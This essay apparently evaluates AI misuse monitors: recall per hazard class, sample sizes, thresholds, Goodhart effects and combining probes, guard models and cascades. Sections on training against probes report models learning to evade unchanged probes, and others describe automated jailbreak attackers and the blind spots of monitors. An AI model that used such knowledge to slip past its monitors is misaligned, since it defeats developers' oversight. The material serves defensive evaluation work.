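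A probe can easily pass this test for the wrong reason. If all twelve classes come from the same benchmark, it can learn the benchmark's style, as Shah and colleagues' 55 probes seem to have done. The left-out class should therefore also come from a different source. Even then, it will be a class that somebody thought of, so the test will tend to overstate how well the probe detects hazards that nobody foresaw. Existing benchmarks do little to fill this gap. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of their 210 benchmarks tested only for predefined, known risks, and just two tested for entirely unforeseen ones.

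Comparing a probe with a trivial baseline, such as a word list, shows whether the probe adds anything. At the same false-alarm rate, the probe should catch more cases in each hazard class. This is hard to establish with small samples. Suppose a probe catches 40 of 60 cases and a word list catches 32 of the same 60. Only the cases on which they disagree matter for the comparison. If the probe alone caught 12 and the word list alone caught 4, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

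### How many cases each class needs

If a monitor misses a share *m* of the cases in a class, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a developer who sees no misses can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below *m*. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*) ≈ 3 / *m*

So with no misses in *n* cases, the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Each miss during the test increases the number of cases needed for the same bound:

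| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The developer should set the number of cases before testing. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep adding cases after a miss until the bound looks good.

The ten cases of class C in the first table are far too few to estimate recall well. A monitor that caught none of them could still have a true recall of up to 26%, and one that caught all ten could still miss up to 26% of cases in general. For a monitor with a recall of about 60%, 100 cases give a margin of error of about ±10 points.

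Testing several classes also raises the chance that at least one conclusion is wrong. With twelve classes and a 95% bound on each, that chance can be as high as 46%. To be 95% confident in all twelve bounds at once, the developer needs 107 cases per class without a miss, or 1,284 in total, instead of 59 per class.

BioTIER is large by these standards, with 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics and 149 on other research that could be misused. A monitor that caught them all would have a miss rate below about 1.2% in the first group and 2% in the second. Bounds for narrower groups would be much weaker. BioTIER distinguishes seven types of prompt by biological agent, including viruses, toxins and prions. If the 249 prompts were spread evenly across these types, catching every prompt of one type would only show that the miss rate for that type was below about 8%.

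All these numbers assume that the cases are independent. Fifty rewordings of one request are closer to one case than to fifty, because a monitor that misses one will probably miss most of the others. To account for this, *BioFirewall* groups its 200 sequences into 143 clusters and treats each cluster as a unit when calculating margins of error.

### Audits of unflagged traffic

The most direct way to find missed hazards is to read a random sample of the requests that the monitor did not flag, but this is slow when hazards are rare. If 1 unflagged request in 100,000 is hazardous, a reviewer needs to read about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a minute each, that takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

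Smaller audits can be falsely reassuring. In the earlier example of a million requests, the monitor flagged 90 real hazards and missed 10, but its operator knows only about the 90. Suppose the operator reads 10,000 of the roughly 990,000 unflagged requests and finds nothing. The rest could still contain almost 300 hazards, so recall could be from 23% to 100%.

Reviewers can save time by focusing on requests that scored just below the threshold. If the top 1% of unflagged requests contained half of the missed hazards, the rate there would be 1 in 2,000, and 6,000 samples would be enough. This works well for hazards that the monitor nearly caught, but it does not help with a missed class, because those hazards score like harmless requests and are spread through the whole range.

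### Planted test cases

Because random audits find so little, developers also write hazardous requests themselves and insert them into the traffic as test cases. The developer knows how many there are, so 59 test cases in a class can bound the proxy's miss rate for that class at 5%, however rare the hazard is in real use. If the reviewers don't know which requests are tests, the test also shows whether they respond correctly to an alarm.

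Planted cases cannot show how common a hazard is, because the developer decides how many to insert. They also cannot reveal a hazard that nobody thought to plant. Even within a known class, they measure recall only on the kinds of attack the developer imagined. A real attacker may know more, spend longer or write differently. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists the difficulty of imitating such attackers among the main obstacles to measuring misuse. Some imitations would be dangerous or unethical, so testers use milder substitutes.

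Random audits don't have this bias because they sample what users send, so the two methods work best together. When an audit does find a missed hazard, the developer can write 59 new cases like it to find out whether the miss was isolated or the proxy misses the whole class.

### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Developers often choose a threshold by trying several on test data and keeping the one that looks best. The error rate measured on that data tends to be lower than the error rate on new data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that correct for this. The paper's monitor receives a safety score after each step of a model's output and raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold *λ*.

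The first method, conformal risk control, uses a calibration set of *n* outputs known to be safe. If *k* of them would set off an alarm at some point, the method picks the highest *λ* for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 999 safe outputs and *ε* at 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 safe outputs, no threshold qualifies. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, so the false-alarm rate for one particular set can exceed 1%.

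The second method is more cautious. It requires an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate to be at most *ε*, which keeps the true rate within the limit for, say, 95% of calibration sets. With an exact binomial bound, the threshold could flag at most four of the 999 safe outputs.

Both methods kept false alarms under control in the experiments, but recall varied greatly. Recall was close to 100% on FineHarm, a dataset of harmful exchanges, where a small model trained on that dataset's training examples produced the scores. It stayed below 80% on conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful replies, where Llama Guard produced the scores.

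Another experiment tested the monitor on mistakes in mathematical solutions. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, it caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when a separate model scored each step. It caught only about half when it used the solving model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra compute to obtain.

A guarantee on false alarms does not guarantee recall, because the calculation uses only safe examples. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet a 1% false-alarm guarantee by flagging about 1% of safe outputs, but it would also catch only about 1% of unsafe ones.

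Schirmer and colleagues also reverse the method to limit misses. The developer calibrates on *n*₀ unsafe outputs and picks the lowest *λ* for which (misses + 1) / (*n*₀ + 1) is at most *ε*. A 5% limit needs at least 19 unsafe outputs, and with exactly 19, none can be missed. That is fewer than the 59 in the table above because this guarantee, too, holds only on average.

Setting the threshold to reach a target recall also determines the false-alarm rate. In a missed class, where the score carries no information about the hazard, reaching 95% recall would mean flagging about 95% of harmless traffic. Changing the threshold would not help, because the score would still flag harmful and harmless traffic at about the same rate.

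A guarantee on misses applies only to the mix of cases in the calibration set. If 1% of those cases belong to class C, a monitor can miss all of them and still meet a 5% limit on misses. To protect every class, the developer has to calibrate a threshold for each one separately and use the threshold that flags the most cases. The hardest class then determines the number of false alarms. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases, which is more reasonable for a model's arithmetic mistakes than for people trying to avoid detection.

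### What published standards require for each class

Developers have no agreed standard to follow. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the premise that there is no accepted way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. Other documents cover parts of the procedure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a general process for developers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of many models against warning levels.

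| Document | What developers should test or report for each class |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | State what the safeguards must prevent, gather evidence that they do, and reassess them regularly |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | List the tests and results for each threat profile, have testers try to bypass the safeguards, and check misuse detection periodically |
| METR | Assess cyber-attacks, mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and manipulation separately, and disclose sample sizes |
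| GovAI | Report results for each biological risk category, and false alarms on harmless prompts |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | For biology, reach at least 80% refusal on each of two named test sets |

The UK and US institutes let developers decide how much recall is enough. This is understandable, since a miss rate that is acceptable for insults would be reckless for biological weapons. But a developer could follow either process carefully and still accept a recall of 30% in some hazard class.

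The 80% figure is at least a standard that a model can fail. It applies to a model's refusals, but it would be a low bar for a monitor. If a monitor caught 80% of attempts and attempts were independent, someone who tried five different wordings would have about a two-in-three chance of getting past it.

Much of the evidence these documents call for comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, METR's template suggests verifying that thousands of hours of red-teaming turn up no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards on any request. Red-teaming is better than a fixed test set at finding the weakest point, but it doesn't measure recall. One successful attack shows that the miss rate is above zero, but not whether it is 1% or 90%.

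A search for universal jailbreaks can also overlook a hazard class that the monitor misses, because nobody needs a jailbreak for a hazard that the monitor doesn't detect. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates tests for general weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks, from tests of whether safeguards work in a particular domain, such as biology. Only the domain-specific tests can reveal a missed class.

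GovAI's recommendations come closest to giving readers the information they need. They call for results broken down by category, with false-alarm rates, and for separate results when the same model is offered with different safeguards. Adding the sample sizes that METR's template requires would let readers calculate their own confidence bounds. But GovAI's recommendations cover only biological misuse, so a developer could adopt them in full and publish nothing about how well the same monitor detects fraud or self-harm.

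## What happens to a proxy once people act on it

Validation shows how well a proxy tracks hazards before anyone has acted on the proxy. Developers then block the requests that a monitor flags, train models to get better scores, and replace old models with new ones. Any of these actions can change how the proxy relates to the hazards. A proxy that predicted harm well in testing can therefore be a poor measure of whether an intervention has reduced harm.

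### The harms that remain after blocking

The mix of harms changes even if nobody adapts to the monitor. In the earlier example of 1,000 hazardous cases in three classes, suppose the developer blocks every case the monitor flags.

| Class | Cases before | Share before | Recall | Cases left | Share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90% | 93.1% | 62.1 | 56.5% |
| B | 90 | 9% | 57.4% | 38.3 | 34.9% |
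| C | 10 | 1% | 5.7% | 9.4 | 8.6% |

Blocking prevents 89% of the harmful events but hardly any in class C, so class C grows from 1% of the events to about 9% of those left. If each class C event does 100 times as much harm as any other event, class C's share of the total harm rises from 50% to 90%.

A second monitor with the same recall in each class, and with misses independent of the first monitor's, would catch only 73% of the cases the first monitor missed, rather than the original 89%, because a larger share of them belong to the difficult classes. The log of flagged cases is even less representative. About 94% of its entries belong to class A and, on average, fewer than one entry belongs to class C, so a developer who retrained the monitor on this log would learn almost nothing about the class the monitor misses.

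### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Blocking flagged cases at least reduces harm in this example. Acting on a proxy can also make the outcome worse, as medical researchers found with surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. For example, a cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

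In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate, which Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, write as

treatment ⊥ outcome | surrogate

This means that once we know a patient's surrogate value, learning whether they were treated gives no further information about their outcome. For a language model, the treatment might be safety training and the surrogate a harm score. The criterion then requires that replies with the same harm score be equally likely to be harmful before and after training. If the training merely teaches the model milder wording, low-scoring replies will be more likely to be harmful than before, and the criterion fails.

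Researchers use a surrogate to avoid collecting data on the outcome, but testing the criterion requires that data. The result also applies only to the treatment tested, so a surrogate that is valid for one drug may not be valid for another.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, people who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so doctors hoped the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Its 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to the trial's registry entry as reproduced by Veeva.

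Doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded. According to the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, they looked for a drug that suppressed 80–90% of a patient's abnormal beats. They then gave these responders either a drug or a placebo at random. This made the trial a severe test of the proxy, because the drugs had already suppressed abnormal beats in the patients who went on to receive them.

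The trial stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. According to the final counts in NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

A third drug, moricizine, remained in the trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers changed the entry rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. In August 1991 they stopped the moricizine part early too, again because of excess deaths.

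Extra beats were a good predictor, and the drugs did suppress them. The beats may have been largely a sign of damaged heart muscle, which the drugs did not repair while doing harm in some other way. The researchers could not establish the mechanism. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors have since applied the result too broadly, to heart conditions the trial did not cover. The trial is strong evidence against using these drugs after a heart attack, but it does not show that suppressing extra beats is harmful in every patient.

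### The surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate on average, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome on average, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example with two groups of patients. In the table, the survival rates under placebo and drug follow from the other figures.

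| | Group 1 (30% of patients) | Group 2 (70% of patients) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat on placebo | 98% | 2% | 31% |
| Regular heartbeat on the drug | 79% | 99% | 93% |
| Survival with a regular heartbeat | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Survival without one | 0% | 98% | 69% |
| Survival on placebo | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Survival on the drug | 77% | 99% | 93% |

The drug gives a regular heartbeat to nearly everyone in group 2, who hardly need it, but causes some patients in group 1 to lose theirs and die. The share of patients with a regular heartbeat triples, but the survival rate falls by five percentage points.

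Within each group, heartbeat and survival change in the same direction, so a doctor who could tell the groups apart would see the problem. The same paradox can arise across hazard classes in AI. Suppose safety training makes a model refuse nearly all mildly rude requests but slightly weakens its refusal of weapons requests. The average refusal rate rises, but total harm may rise too. Unlike the doctor, the developer usually knows which class a test request belongs to, and can avoid the mistake by measuring the effect of training on each class separately.

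Yin and colleagues also show that, when the treatment works only through the surrogate, the paradox is ruled out if the surrogate's effect on the outcome exceeds a threshold calculated from the data. A positive effect alone is not enough. In this example, a regular heartbeat raises survival by 30 points on average, which is below the threshold of about 37.

A treatment that helps on average can still hurt many people. Ma and colleagues construct a case that satisfies Prentice's criterion, where the treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points but harms 23.5% of individuals.

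### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the idea and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

This can happen for several reasons, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort into four variants.

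| Variant | What goes wrong | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best score also selects for luck | A developer tests 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score |
| Extremal | The proxy reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds | Longer answers are usually better, so a developer rewards length until the answers are far too long |
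| Causal | The person using the proxy changes it without changing the hazard | A developer trains a model to avoid alarming words, and its harm score falls while its advice stays dangerous |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the proxy | A company plans its training run to stay just below a compute threshold |

The regressional variant affects every imperfect proxy, but it is fairly mild. If chance accounts for half the variation in safety scores, and both chance and true safety follow bell curves, a version that scores 6 points above average is probably about 3 points safer than average. The developer still gains from choosing that version, and can get a fair estimate of the gain by testing it on new prompts.

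In the other variants, improving the proxy can do nothing for the goal or even work against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a reversal with reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts. In one experiment, a language model wrote *n* answers to each prompt and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. As *n* increased, the true score followed

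true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the loss in true score.

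Noise with a bell-shaped distribution would only have slowed the rise in the true score, so the decline must have had another cause. Gao and colleagues think the cause was mainly extremal, because the selected answers became unlike those the proxy was trained on. They consider their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the experiment does not test the adversarial variant.

The distribution of a proxy's errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. A monitor that is usually right but occasionally very wrong may therefore test well and still be dangerous to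 optimise against.

### Training a model against a probe

A developer could use an activation probe as a training signal by rewarding the model for activations that the probe classifies as harmless. The model might become less harmful, or it might keep the harmful behaviour and change only its activations, in which case the developer would also lose a working monitor. For this reason, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on such signals "the most forbidden technique".

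In September, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reported experiments on three open models. Two of them readily complied with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B, which had no safety training of this kind. The researchers trained these two to be less harmful and a third, Qwen3-14B, to be more honest. Each round of training had four steps:

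1. The model wrote replies to a set of prompts.
2. One or more probes scored the activations for every token of the replies.
3. The training procedure adjusted a small set of added weights to move the scores to the harmless or honest side of each probe's boundary. A penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original ones.
4. The researchers either left the probes unchanged or updated them on the new activations, using the same labelled examples as before.

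The models learned to satisfy unchanged probes completely, but their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially with updated probes. Honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several, and the model kept its general abilities.

The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models to test whether harm and dishonesty were still detectable. For harmfulness, the new probes had an AUROC of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they had an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

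This is good evidence that training against a probe need not destroy the information that a monitor relies on. But a developer cannot assume the old probe will still work, because the models trained against unchanged probes learned to evade them. The main test of detectability also used labelled replies from the same datasets as the probes' training examples. For harmfulness, these replies came from a public collection, so the test shows that the models still distinguished harmful text from harmless text. It does not show that a probe would detect the harmful replies the models still wrote.

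The improvement in behaviour was also odd, since the models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as a word for a delicious dish. Others, especially Mistral, produced broken text. The probes penalised harmful activations without specifying what a good reply would be. Replies stayed coherent after the honesty training.

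Earlier studies found that training a model against a detector can teach it to evade the detector, depending on the detector's quality and the training method. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the probe remained usable after helping to choose which of two replies the model should prefer. When the probe's score was instead added as a penalty during training on toxic data, the model partly evaded the probe. Retraining the probe helped, but using several probes at once added little.

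The September results with unchanged probes agree with these findings, so the disagreement is mainly about whether updating a probe is enough. The experiments so far used models with at most 14 billion parameters and limited how much those models could change. The attacks in the September study were also not designed to defeat the probes. A more capable model under stronger training might evade even a probe that the developer keeps updating. Updating also relies on labelled examples, so it doesn't help with hazard classes missing from those examples.

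### Using an old probe on a new model

Even if nobody trains against a probe, it can become less reliable when the developer replaces the model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which had learned only to predict text. Each probe was then applied unchanged to two successors of its base model, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

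The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose harmless questions contain the same alarming words as its harmful ones. On held-out XSTest prompts, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88–0.93 on the base models, and moving to a successor changed it by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set, mostly OR-Bench prompts, the AUROC on the base models was much lower (0.67–0.84), but the change was again small, from −0.015 to +0.053.

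The probes kept their ranking ability even though the successors represented harm somewhat differently. The direction in the activations that separates harmful prompts from safe ones had rotated by 17° to 35°. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, so a developer should test the old probe on the new model instead of comparing directions.

Thresholds were much less reliable. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, which tended to get lower scores. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the reasoning models, the range rose to 38–68%.

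AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on a threshold. If a new model increases every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same but the monitor raises more false alarms.

Whether a probe keeps working after further training may depend on where it reads the activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes that identify a text's authorship to compare models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes that read the text itself hardly changed, but training rearranged the information at the point where the model forms its answer and sometimes made it harder to read. If the same is true of probes for harm, one that reads the user's request should transfer better than one that reads just before the reply.

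The link between a probe and behaviour can also weaken gradually. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a harmless trait, a tendency to bring up owls, through ten generations of models. The share of replies showing the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth, while the probe's reading fell much less. Nobody had trained the models to evade the probe. A developer who relied on the first generation's probe readings would have greatly overestimated how often the tenth generation showed the trait.

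### When to validate a proxy again

These results suggest repeating the validation after certain events as well as at regular intervals. The table lists the main events and the most urgent check for each.

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a new or further-trained version of the model | Recall in each class and false alarms at the current threshold |
| The service gains a new product, language or group of users | False alarms on the new traffic, and whether the threshold still suits it |
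| The developer uses the score to train a model or choose between versions | How often replies with the same score are harmful, before and after |
| The monitor starts to block requests, or blocks more of them | A random sample of unflagged requests |
| Flags fall while complaints or incidents do not | Recall in each class, with newly written cases |

The check for a model trained on the score is a version of Prentice's criterion. Suppose people label 300 replies from each version of the model, all with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, and find that 5% were harmful before training and 15% after. Replies in that range are now three times as likely to be harmful, so a drop in the average score would exaggerate the improvement.

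If a monitor flagged 90 real hazards last month and 45 this month, there may be half as many hazards, or the monitor may be catching half as large a share of them. Planted test cases can help distinguish these explanations. If the monitor still catches 54 of 60 planted cases, as it did before, its recall on that kind of request has probably not changed. But if users have learned to word their requests differently, the monitor will still catch the old planted cases even if it misses the reworded requests, so the developer needs to write new cases based on recent traffic.

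## Choosing and combining proxies

A developer who tests each hazard class separately usually ends up with several imperfect monitors and too little money to run them all. A table with a row for each monitor and a column for each hazard class makes it easier to choose which ones to run. Each cell gives the monitor's recall for that class. The table should also list each monitor's false-alarm rate and running cost, which this invented example measures as a percentage of the compute the main model uses.

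| Monitor | Fraud | Cyber-attacks | Weapons | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on many harms | 80% | 70% | 20% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| General guard model | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Weapons classifier | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0.3% | 10% |

The recall figures must come from the same threshold as the false-alarm rate. If nobody has tested a monitor on a kind of hazard, the safest recall to enter for it is zero.

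Kramár and colleagues compared monitors for cyber-attacks in a table of this kind, with types of attack as its columns, and no monitor was best in every column. The comparison also shows the danger of choosing by a single overall score. Their attention probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts, while the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55%. Yet the probe had the lower overall error (3.5% against 3.7%), because the overall score gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, and the probe raised few of those.

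### Raising the lowest recall or reducing expected harm

Suppose the monitors in the invented example may add at most 15% to the compute and flag at most 1% of harmless requests. The developer can combine the probe with either of the other monitors, but using both of the others would exceed these limits. Suppose also that a million requests include 1,000 frauds that each do 1 unit of harm, 100 cyber-attacks that each do 5, and one weapons request that does 100. A pair flags a request if either monitor does, and we assume for now that the two monitors' misses are independent.

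| Choice | Fraud | Cyber-attacks | Weapons | Lowest recall | Harm missed, of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 80% | 70% | 20% | 20% | 430 |
| Guard model alone | 90% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 420 |
| Weapons classifier alone | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 1,505 |
| Probe and guard model | 98% | 85% | 44% | 44% | 151 |
| Probe and weapons classifier | 80% | 70% | 96% | 70% | 354 |

A developer who wants to raise the lowest class recall should pair the probe with the weapons classifier. Pairing it with the guard model is better for reducing expected harm, since it leaves less than half as much, but this pair misses most weapons requests.

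Choosing the monitor with the highest minimum recall ignores how severe each hazard is. If the table had a column for mild insults and every monitor detected them poorly, the choice would depend on that column alone. Minimising expected harm accounts for severity but relies on guesses about rare events. If a weapons request did 500 units of harm instead of 100, the weapons classifier would be the better choice on this measure too, and nobody can estimate that harm to within a factor of five.

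I would expect most developers to want a mixture of the two.

A workable compromise is to set a minimum recall for classes in which a single miss could be catastrophic and then, among the options that meet it, to pick the one that misses the least harm. With a minimum of 90% for weapons, that option is the probe combined with the weapons classifier. Water regulators did something similar when they adopted a separate indicator for each class of pathogen.

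### Why a second monitor adds less than expected

The table assumed that the monitors' misses were independent. Two monitors that each miss 30% of hazardous requests would then both miss only 9%. In practice, a request that gets past one monitor is often more likely to get past another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two monitors that read the same requests:

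share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the monitors' miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If both miss rates are 30% and the correlation is 0.6, the share that both monitors miss is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 21.6%. Adding the second monitor lowers the miss rate by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 21 if the misses were uncorrelated. It also adds false alarms, so if each monitor flags 1% of harmless requests, the pair flags up to 2%.

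In the invented example, a correlation of 0.6 would greatly weaken the case for the guard model. Pairing the guard model with the probe would leave 303 units of harm instead of 151. The weapons classifier would then be the better choice on expected harm if a weapons request did more than about 180 units of harm, down from 490.

Two monitors' misses can correlate even when the monitors have nothing in common, because some requests are harder for any monitor to catch. Suppose that 40% of hazardous requests use indirect wording, and that each monitor misses 75% of those and none of the rest, so each misses 30% overall. Even if their misses are independent among the indirect requests, both monitors miss 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 22.5% of all hazardous requests, and the correlation between their misses is 0.64.

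Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they hoped that independently written versions of a program would rarely fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of checks on AI agents' actions, credits Knight and Leveson with measuring how that assumption failed.

### Pairs of monitors under one false-alarm budget

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors described earlier on the 344 requests that Gemma refused in their most explicit form but answered in a milder one. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them. The best pair, gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard, missed 108 with each monitor at its own 1% threshold and either able to raise an alarm. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when its threshold was set to flag the same share.

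Karne tested pairs of monitors that flagged a request when either monitor raised an alarm, and held each pair to a total false-alarm rate of 1%. No pair did better than the best single monitor, which missed 153 requests. The best pair missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184. The difference between 153 and 163 is too small to show that the pair was worse, especially since 17–25% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts changed from one run to the next.

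Correlated misses explain only part of this result. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed requests together more often than independent monitors would, but never by more than about 13%. The best pair would still have missed 149 requests if its misses had been independent. The thresholds had a larger effect, because they had to be stricter to keep two monitors within a single false-alarm limit. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, WildGuard alone missed 221 requests, compared with 177 at 1%.

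The low correlation may also be due to how the requests were chosen. All 344 were hard to recognise in the wording that Gemma answered, so the comparison left out the easy requests that both monitors would catch. The correlation in the example with indirect wording also disappears if we look only at the indirect requests.

Averaging the two monitors' scores can catch more harmful prompts for the same number of false alarms, because two fairly high scores can raise an alarm when neither would alone. To put the monitors on the same scale, Karne ranked each score against the scores of harmless prompts and averaged the ranks. This reduced the best pair's misses to 133, but no other pair beat the best single monitor. Averaging made every pair that included Llama Guard 3 worse, because its weak scores diluted those of the better monitor.

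### A stack of seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a larger combination, with seven safeguards, on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. The safeguards included a guard model, two activation probes, a filter for unlikely text and a system prompt that encouraged refusal. An automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, adapting its wording to each safeguard.

The guard model provided nearly all the protection, reducing the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. The next best safeguard reduced it only to 65%. All seven safeguards together reduced it to 2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for the guard model alone. The attacker also succeeded at least as often against each of four assembled pairs as against the stronger safeguard in that pair alone.

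The extra safeguards made the system less useful to ordinary users. The guard model alone left 26 of 100 harmless prompts unanswered, while the full stack left 83 unanswered. Testing the seven safeguards separately would have led to an estimate of 60, because the stack refused 23 prompts that no safeguard refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads, which can affect both the model and the probes.

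Separate tests also underestimated the attacker's success. Without the guard model, the attacker beat all six remaining safeguards in separate tests on 47% of requests, but beat the assembled stack on 57%. Some of that gap probably comes from chance. The attacker succeeded on 74% of requests against the unprotected model, but its successes in two such runs correlated at only 0.62, so by the formula, it would succeed in both runs on about 67% of requests. Requiring success in both runs would therefore lower the measured success rate even though neither run had any safeguards.

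The same comparison helps explain why safeguards seem to fail together. Apart from pairs that included the guard model, correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and none was clearly above the 0.62 found with no safeguard. Differences in how easily Vicuna answered each request accounted for about 71% of the average correlation. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, such differences accounted for only 34%.

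This is weak evidence about combining good monitors, because four of the seven safeguards almost never changed the outcome on the attacker's prompts. It is better evidence for testing the whole system together, including on harmless requests, instead of calculating its performance from separate tests of each safeguard.

### How a cascade works

Running every monitor on every request also wastes compute. A cascade runs a cheap monitor first and uses a costlier one only when the cheap monitor is unsure. Kramár and colleagues describe a version with two thresholds, which here are set at 0.2 and 0.9:

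1. A probe gives the request a score from 0 to 1.
2. If the score is 0.2 or below, the cascade allows the request.
3. If the score is 0.9 or above, the cascade flags the request.
4. If the score is in between, a language model reads the request and decides.

The table shows how three invented groups of requests move through this cascade. The language model flags 90% of the hazardous requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones.

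| Requests | Allowed by the probe | Sent to the language model | Flagged by the probe | Flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 92% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| Hazard class A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 84% |
| Hazard class B | 85% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the language model reads only about 8% of requests, and the cascade costs about 8% as much as sending it every request. The cascade works well for class A, but the probe scores 85% of class B as clearly safe, so those requests never reach the language model. Even a perfect language model would raise recall in class B only to 15%.

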